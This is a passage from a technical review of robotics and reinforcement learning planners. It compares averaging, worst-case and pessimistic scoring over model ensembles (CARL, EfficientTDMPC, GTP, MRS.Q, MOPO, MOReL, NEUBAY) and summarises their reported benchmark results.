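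EPOpt can also update its distribution of simulators with data from the target system. The worst tenth is then taken from the simulators that still fit the data, which addresses the objection that worst-case methods don't use evidence. In a test where the target was far from the initial distribution, the hopper could move forward without falling after five trials on the target and had a good policy after eleven.

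### CARL: caution in an unfamiliar environment

The next comparison returns to planning with learned models. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, trained ensembles of three to five networks in a range of practice environments, then let the robot loose in a new one where accidents ended the episode. The robot kept learning as it went. They compared three ways of scoring plans:

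- The standard planner uses the average predicted reward over all simulated particles, as PETS does.
- CARL (Reward) counts only the worst half of the particles.
- CARL (State) uses the average reward minus a very large penalty for predicted catastrophes. The size of the penalty depends on how many networks give a catastrophe a probability above 50 per cent.

The worst-half rule is a mild form of CVaR. It pools particles from all the networks, so it doesn't isolate model error when the networks are probabilistic.

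Both cautious planners, the two versions of CARL, did well at balancing a pole on a cart. The practice poles were 0.4 to 0.8 long, and the longest test pole was 2.5. Nearly every episode ended in a fall with all the planners, but both versions of CARL delayed the fall and got best returns above 70, while the standard planner barely improved over ten episodes.

CARL (Reward), which uses the worst-half rule, did badly on two other tasks. In one, the half-cheetah had to run with a front foot disabled after training with other joints disabled. Its best returns were about 1,400 with CARL (State), nearly 1,200 with the standard planner and 750 with CARL (Reward). In the other, a robot hand rotated two balls in its palm. CARL (Reward) matched the standard planner's returns with a familiar ball size but got lower returns with unfamiliar sizes. At every size, it dropped the balls more often than the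 standard planner did, while CARL (State) dropped them less often.

The fourth task was to drive a car around a corner without touching the edge of the road. The widest test car was at least twice as wide as any practice car, and only CARL (State) could make the turn with it. CARL (State) drove more slowly and took a wider line.

For the half-cheetah, part of the explanation may be that practice episodes didn't end when the robot's head hit the floor, whereas test episodes did. The models could therefore predict rewards after an impact that the robot would never collect in a test, and averaging over the worst half of these predictions doesn't correct them. This explanation doesn't fit the ball task, where dropping a ball carries a large negative reward and also ended practice episodes. In that task, the hand may be more likely to drop a ball when it moves hesitantly.

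CARL (State) averages over the networks and accounts for danger in its objective, so its success isn't evidence for worst-case planning itself.

More caution didn't reliably help CARL (State) either. Zhang and colleagues lowered the threshold from 50 to 25 per cent for counting a network's prediction as a catastrophe. The car then often didn't turn, and sometimes hit other parts of the road edge that it hadn't encountered during practice. Raising the threshold to 75 per cent gave the best results in familiar conditions on the pole and driving tasks, but the most collisions for wide cars.

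Zhang and colleagues report the best return in any episode so far, averaged over ten random seeds. A planner with erratic results benefits from this measure because only its best episode counts. If anything, this should have helped the standard planner.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly compare some form of averaging with a single model, or a form of pessimism other than the worst case with an average. *Reservoir Predictive Path Integral Control for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) compares averaging with a single model. Minimising the expected cost over many sampled model parameters lowered the control cost by 7 per cent compared with planning on one model, but increased the time per decision from 0.030 to 0.044 seconds. The comparison does not include a worst-case planner.

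*Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) comes closer. Its planner, GTP, has five dynamics models and two scoring rules. It uses one rule to choose the actions that the robot executes. It uses the other to score the plans it learns from, both to estimate long-run returns and to propose better plans. By default, GTP acts on the lowest of the five predicted costs and learns from the median.

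The optimistic rules worked badly for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose episodes end if it becomes unstable. A plan that looks excellent under one model may topple the robot. Acting on the median and learning from the worst-case cost gave much better results. GTP keeps the optimistic rules for tasks that can't end early, such as the half-cheetah and moving objects with a robot arm.

The Ant comparison changes the rules for learning and acting together, so it can't separate their effects. Tests on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, suggest that the return is more sensitive to the learning rule. The full system had a return of 5,546. Replacing the conservative rule for learning reduced this to 3,567, while replacing the optimistic rule for acting gave 5,238, a difference about as large as its standard error. With only one dynamics model, the return was 1,998. Even in its pessimistic form,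 GTP doesn't choose actions by their worst-case cost. The paper's comparisons also use the median rather than the mean.

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the mean with the worst case over value functions, the networks that estimate the return after the planning horizon, rather than over dynamics models. Its planner normally uses the lowest estimate. When it used the mean instead, a normalised performance score fell by 0.33 on one set of tasks and by 0.19 on humanoid robots with hands, but by only 0.02 and 0.04 on two other sets. Planners also exploit errors in value functions, but these errors don't build up along a rollout as errors in dynamics do, so the result may not carry over to dynamics models.

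On image-based tasks, Lu and colleagues compared averages with and without a penalty for disagreement. Each planner chose from a fixed set of candidate plans. Averaging the rescaled costs of three models beat a single model in 16 of 18 combinations of model, task and training method, and closed a median of 2.2 percentage points more of the gap to perfect selection. A penalty with weight 1 reduced this gain to 1.6 points, and a weight of 2 reduced it to 0.7. But when the planner acted and replanned on a block-pushing task, the penalty with weight 1 raised the success rate from 90.8 to 92.0 per cent. This difference is small and comes from only one task, but it suggests that a rule that is slightly worse at ranking a fixed set of plans can be slightly better at controlling a robot.

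### Results side by side

The table includes rules that use only the worst fraction of outcomes, and names the rule that did better on each measure.

| Experiment | How the test differed from training | Measure | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum planner, 5 or 10 models | No change | Cost and falls | Average |
| Pendulum planner, 30 models | No change | Cost | Worst case, by 7% |
| Pendulum planner, 30 models | No change | Falls | Too close to tell |
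| Policies for nine tasks, 3 simulators | Mostly beyond the training range, on one side | Return | Worst case equal or better |
| Hopper policy, 240 simulators per round | Grid of physical properties | Mean return | Average, by 5% at most |
| Hopper policy, 240 simulators per round | Grid of physical properties | 10th percentile of return | Worst tenth, by a factor of 2.1 |
| Pole on a cart, 5 networks | Pole up to three times longer | Best return | Worst half |
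| Half-cheetah, 5 networks | A different disabled joint | Best return | Average, nearly 1,200 against 750 |
| Rotating two balls, 3 networks | Unfamiliar ball sizes | Best return and drops | Average |
| Ant, 5 networks | No change | Return | Learning from the worst case, acting on the median |
| Image-based planning, 3 models | Fixed sets of candidate plans | Gap to perfect selection | Average without a disagreement penalty |

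## When pessimism helps recent planners

When a robot executes a plan, it collects new data that further training can use to correct the models' errors about that plan. If the robot never executes the plan, those errors remain. Several recent planners therefore use one scoring rule for plans they execute and another for plans they only learn from.

When new data can correct errors, even optimism can be sensible. An optimistic planner scores each plan by its lowest cost under any model, min_i J_i(u). In the hedge example, the road costs 30, and the shortcut costs 0 if the robot can get through the hedge, as one model in five predicts, and 50 if it can't. Averaging favours the road for a single trip. But suppose the robot will make the trip n times, and one in five is a fair estimate of the probability. Trying the hedge once loses 20 if it is solid and saves 30 on every trip if it isn't, so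 the expected gain is

0.2 × 30n − 0.8 × 20 = 6n − 16

This is positive for three or more trips. An optimistic planner tries the shortcut through the hedge on the first trip and learns whether it works. Planners that minimise the average or worst-case cost of each trip never learn this, because they keep to the road.

Optimism amounts to deliberate model exploitation. In the earlier calculation with 1,000 equally good plans and independent errors, using the lowest of five predictions underestimates the chosen plan's cost by 3.7, compared with 3.2 for a single model and 1.5 for an average of five. Optimism only makes sense if the robot executes the plan and learns from the result, and if failure is acceptable.

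The same distinction appears in reinforcement learning theory. According to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the standard strategy for agents that collect their own data is to rate uncertain actions above their estimated value. With a fixed dataset, pessimistic methods rate them below it.

### EfficientTDMPC: penalising plans that the robot never executes

*Efficient TDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) builds on an existing planner called BMPC. BMPC uses MPPI to search a few steps ahead, and a value network estimates the return after that. A policy network learns to imitate the planner's choices and suggests candidates for later searches. These choices become outdated as the models improve, so BMPC regularly replans from stored states and trains the policy on the results. The robot doesn't execute these new plans.

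BMPC has one dynamics model, while EfficientTDMPC has four. These four are called "heads" because they share the network that turns observations into features. Each head rolls out the whole plan by itself, as in the TS∞ rule of PETS, and two value networks estimate the return after the last step. Each plan therefore has eight estimated returns, which the planner averages to choose the robot's actions.

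Evers and colleagues added two, four or eight heads to BMPC to measure the effect of ensemble size. On five simulated tasks, the area under the learning curve, which reflects both learning speed and final performance, grew by 10, 22 and 33 per cent respectively. They chose four heads for the full system to limit training time. Averaging the scores of plans may explain only part of these gains, because the reward and value networks also train on the rollouts of all the heads and so learn to compensate for the errors of several models.

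Another test measured model exploitation directly. From 512 stored states in each of four tasks, the researchers planned once with a single dynamics head and a single value network, and once with the average of all eight estimates. They executed the first three actions of each plan in the simulator. Plans made with a single estimate had very high predicted returns, but their simulated returns were much lower and often worse than those of the policy's own action. Plans made with the average had a smaller predicted advantage over the policy, but it was closer to the simulated advantage.

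This is good evidence that averaging reduces exploitation, but the simulated return still includes the value networks' estimate of everything after the third step, so it can contain errors they all share. The test also averages over dynamics heads and value networks together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

For the plans that only train the policy, EfficientTDMPC can add a penalty for disagreement among the eight estimates. In terms of cost, the score is

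mean cost + β × (standard deviation / √8)

With the default β of 10, the penalty is about 3.5 standard deviations. The highest of eight estimates can be at most √7, or about 2.6, standard deviations above their mean, so whenever the estimates differ, the penalised cost is higher than the worst of them. The rule is therefore more pessimistic than the worst-case rule, and such a large penalty can also make the planner reject a plan that is better under every model.

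Evers and colleagues tested the penalty on eight tasks. It helped on tasks that can end early, for example when a humanoid robot falls, but not on the others. On a humanoid walking task, they tried β values of 1, 3, 10 and 30. The best was 10, and even 30 was better than no penalty. The full system therefore uses the penalty only on tasks that can end early. They based this rule on a few tasks from the same benchmarks they use to evaluate the system, and they acknowledge that they haven't shown it works elsewhere.

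Early endings probably matter because they greatly increase the reward lost to some mistakes. A robot that stumbles in a fixed-length task loses some reward and carries on, but if a fall ends the episode, it loses all the later reward too.

Adding the same penalty when choosing the robot's actions brought no further improvement on four humanoid tasks. This fits the idea that pessimism is most useful where new data can't correct mistakes. For plans that the robot doesn't execute, cutting the search from 512 samples to 64 slightly improved learning on humanoid tasks and slightly worsened it on the other benchmark. A smaller search may help because it finds fewer plans that score well only because of the models' errors.

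### Generative Trajectory Planning: optimism that fails when a fall ends the episode

GTP, the planner from *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning*, uses a generative network to propose 32 action sequences, then refines them and scores them under five dynamics models. By default, it chooses actions using the lowest of the five costs and learns from the median, so one model's optimistic error has little effect on training.

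This combination worked well on the half-cheetah, where GTP's return was 13,944 and the next best method's was 12,216. It failed on Ant, where small prediction errors build up until the robot becomes unstable and the episode ends. The pessimistic pair of rules (the median for acting and the highest cost for learning) did much better, which is evidence against optimism. It doesn't show that the worst-case rule is better than the mean, because neither version used the mean.

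The median can differ a lot from the mean. In the staircase example, a planner that averages over five models rejects the fast route if one of them predicts a fall. The median cost is still only 10, so a planner that uses the median takes the fast route. Using the median protects the Ant from one model's overly optimistic prediction, but not from a danger that only one or two of the five models predict.

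The evidence that optimism speeds up learning is also unclear. On Walker2d, the variant without optimistic acting had a lower return than the full system for most of training, although it nearly caught up. But according to the appendix, GTP uses the pessimistic pair of rules on all tasks that can end early, including Walker2d. The full system should therefore already have been acting on the median, and the paper doesn't explain what the variant used instead.

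### MRS.Q: pessimism about what happens after the plan

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* starts from MR.Q, which learns a dynamics model only to obtain useful features and doesn't plan with it. A policy network chooses the actions. The paper first adds an MPPI search that looks three steps ahead, then develops a version called MRS.Q, which has only one dynamics model and scores each plan by the lowest return that any of ten value networks predicts.

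The table shows average scores on four sets of tasks. Higher is better, and the Gym scores use a different scale from the rest.

| Method | Gym | DeepMind Control Suite | Humanoid without hands | Humanoid with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Adding search cut the Gym score by more than half and helped only on the humanoid with hands. An inaccurate dynamics model doesn't seem to be the reason, because TD-MPC2, a planner with similarly accurate predictions, benefited from the same search on nearly all the Control Suite tasks.

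*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* attributes the damage to a mismatch in training. Search chooses the actions that the robot executes, but the value networks' training targets use the next action chosen by the policy network. The value networks therefore have to estimate returns for actions that the robot may never have tried. Adding search to MR.Q made them overestimate returns in nearly every environment examined, and taking the minimum over ten networks greatly reduced this overestimation.

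Ten value networks were enough for MRS.Q. Using two instead lowered the Gym score by 0.63 and the score for the humanoid with hands by 0.40. Using five lowered them by 0.37 and 0.13, and using twenty made little difference. These tests changed only the number of value networks, although MRS.Q also differs from MR.Q in other ways, such as the form of its features. Taking a minimum over ten value networks in TD-MPC2 raised its scores by 0.02 to 0.11, with the clearest gain on the humanoid with hands.

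MRS.Q did worse when it used the mean instead of the minimum for acting. This seems to conflict with EfficientTDMPC, where extra pessimism in acting didn't help. A possible explanation is that MRS.Q's planner scores the end of each plan by assuming that the policy takes the next action. The robot executes only the first action of the plan and then searches again, so it may never try the policy's action, and the data it collects may not test that part of the score. EfficientTDMPC also averages over several dynamics heads and plan lengths, which may already prevent much of the exploitation of prediction errors.

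MRS.Q therefore supports pessimism about the return beyond the planning horizon, but not necessarily about the dynamics.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent trains on a fixed dataset and can't collect more. Three influential methods use pessimism to keep the agent from exploiting errors in its learned models. They use these models to train a policy rather than to search for a new plan at every step.

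Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, add a penalty to the cost of each step:

c(x, u) + λ e(x, u)

Here u is a single action, and e is an estimate of the model's error for that state and action. If e is at least as large as the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised cost is at least its real cost. The learned policy's real cost then exceeds that of any other policy by at most 2λ times the total error estimate along the other policy's rollout. The error estimate should be small for the policy that collected the data, so MOPO should do at least about as well as that policy.

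The practical version has no such guarantee. For e, it uses the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts for the next state. This is mainly an estimate of noise. Two networks can each predict very little noise but disagree completely about where the robot will end up, and the penalty would not reflect that disagreement.

The penalty still helped. Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with MBPO, the method it builds on, which has no penalty. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert, MOPO averaged 36.7 to MBPO's 23.5 and scored higher on 11 of 12 datasets. The results varied a lot between runs, and on the remaining dataset, a hopper one, MBPO scored 56.0 to MOPO's 23.7.

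MOPO improved on the recorded behaviour despite its pessimism. In one test, the recordings showed a half-cheetah running, but the new task was to jump as high as possible while running. The best recorded episode had a return of 1,809 on the new task. MBPO reached 2,971 and MOPO 4,017.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. When a rollout reaches an unknown pair, it moves to an artificial state called HALT and incurs a high cost at every later step. In practice, MOReL treats a pair as unknown when the models in its ensemble disagree strongly about it, as *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. MOPO's penalty is softer, and Yu and colleagues point out that it lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

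With enough data, the bound on what MOReL loses relative to the best policy depends on how soon that policy would leave the known region. The remaining term is

(2R/(1 − γ)) × E[γ^T]

where R is the largest possible reward or cost per step, γ is the discount factor and T is the time at which the best policy first reaches something unknown. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 181 if T is always 10 and 1.3 if it is always 500. If the best policy needs an unfamiliar action early on, the theory therefore promises very little. MOReL had the best results in 12 of 20 tests, compared with 5 for the best earlier method. That earlier method doesn't use a dynamics model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism.

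*RAMBO-RL* (2022) is closer to the worst-case rule. It changes the learned model adversarially instead of adding a penalty, so the policy trains on dynamics that are unfavourable to it.

### The case against conservatism

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that minimising the expected cost over many models can be better even when the data are fixed. They illustrate this with two slot machines and an agent that will have 100 turns. The data cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time. A large enough penalty for uncertainty makes the agent play the first machine every time.

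An agent that maximises its expected winnings can try the unknown machine and then decide. Suppose it plays the unknown machine ten times and correctly identifies the better one. It can expect about 90 wins if the unknown machine pays out 90 per cent of the time and about 46 if it pays out 10 per cent of the time, compared with 50 if it never tries that machine. Its models don't change during the test, but its policy chooses each action based on the results so far. An agent trained on a fixed dataset can therefore still correct mistakes after training, provided it survives them.

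Ni and colleagues' method, NEUBAY, trains a policy with memory on rollouts from 100 dynamics models, using one model for each rollout. It doesn't penalize uncertainty, but it ends a rollout when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. It then estimates the remaining return with a value network, whereas MOReL imposes a large penalty. NEUBAY therefore uses disagreement to limit the length of rollouts, but not to lower the estimated return of unfamiliar actions.

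The rollouts often last between 64 and 512 steps, far longer than is usual in model-based reinforcement learning. Long rollouts let model errors build up more, but they reduce reliance on the value network, which tends to overestimate the value of unfamiliar actions. The network's estimate after H steps has a weight of γ^H, which for γ = 0.99 is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and less than 0.01 after 512. When Ni and colleagues ended rollouts at a lower level of disagreement, the average score on 12 locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the value networks greatly overestimated returns.

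In their comparison on those 12 datasets, MOPO averaged 70.3, RAMBO 68.9 and VIPO, the best conservative method, 83.6. (MOPO's score is much higher here than in its original paper, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.) NEUBAY was further behind the best conservative methods on the other benchmarks. For example, it scored 28.8 at guiding a four-legged robot through mazes, against 64.9 for the best conservative method. Across all 33 datasets, it had the highest average score on 7, and 3 of these gains were statistically significant.

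NEUBAY did best on low-quality data and on data with moderate coverage of states and actions. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. This may be because models trained on narrow data make more of the same mistakes.

These comparisons involve methods that differ in many ways. A more direct test added a penalty for disagreement to NEUBAY itself. In the table, λ is the penalty per step, in units of reward, when disagreement equals its average over the dataset:

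| Tasks | No penalty | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, D4RL benchmark (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Locomotion, NeoRL benchmark (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Handling objects (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Mazes (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

None of the penalties clearly improved performance on any of the four benchmarks, and large ones usually reduced it. In the mazes, even the smallest penalty ruined performance. This may be because rewards there are rare, so a small penalty at every step can add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal.

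The test somewhat favours having no penalty, however, because Ni and colleagues tuned two other settings for each dataset without a penalty, then kept them when they added one. The averages also hide large differences between datasets. The right penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on one hopper dataset and from 20.8 to 35.9 on a pen-handling task, but each needed a different λ. Finding it requires trials on the real system or a good simulator, which may not be available when the data are fixed. Ni and colleagues, like many others in the field, also tuned NEUBAY's own settings this way.

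Using fewer models also lowered the average score on the 12 locomotion datasets, from 80.1 with 100 models to 71.6 with 20 and 65.9 with 5. The case for averaging with fixed data is therefore weaker for the small ensembles that most planners use. The policy's memory mattered less than one might expect from the slot machines. Without it, the score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on the locomotion datasets and rose slightly on the NeoRL benchmark, though it dropped from 43.2 to 1.3 in the mazes.

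Ni and colleagues recommend their approach where the agent can adapt during use, and suggest bringing back penalties where safety is critical. But penalties are useful only if they reflect real errors. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) warns that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often make performance worse, as happened when a disagreement penalty steered the robot towards obstacles.

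Some agents train on fixed data first and collect more later, so the right amount of caution changes over time. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a fixed penalty may limit exploration once collection begins. Its method, HiP3, therefore treats optimism and pessimism as separate objectives and uses the fixed data to train a set of policies that balance the two differently.
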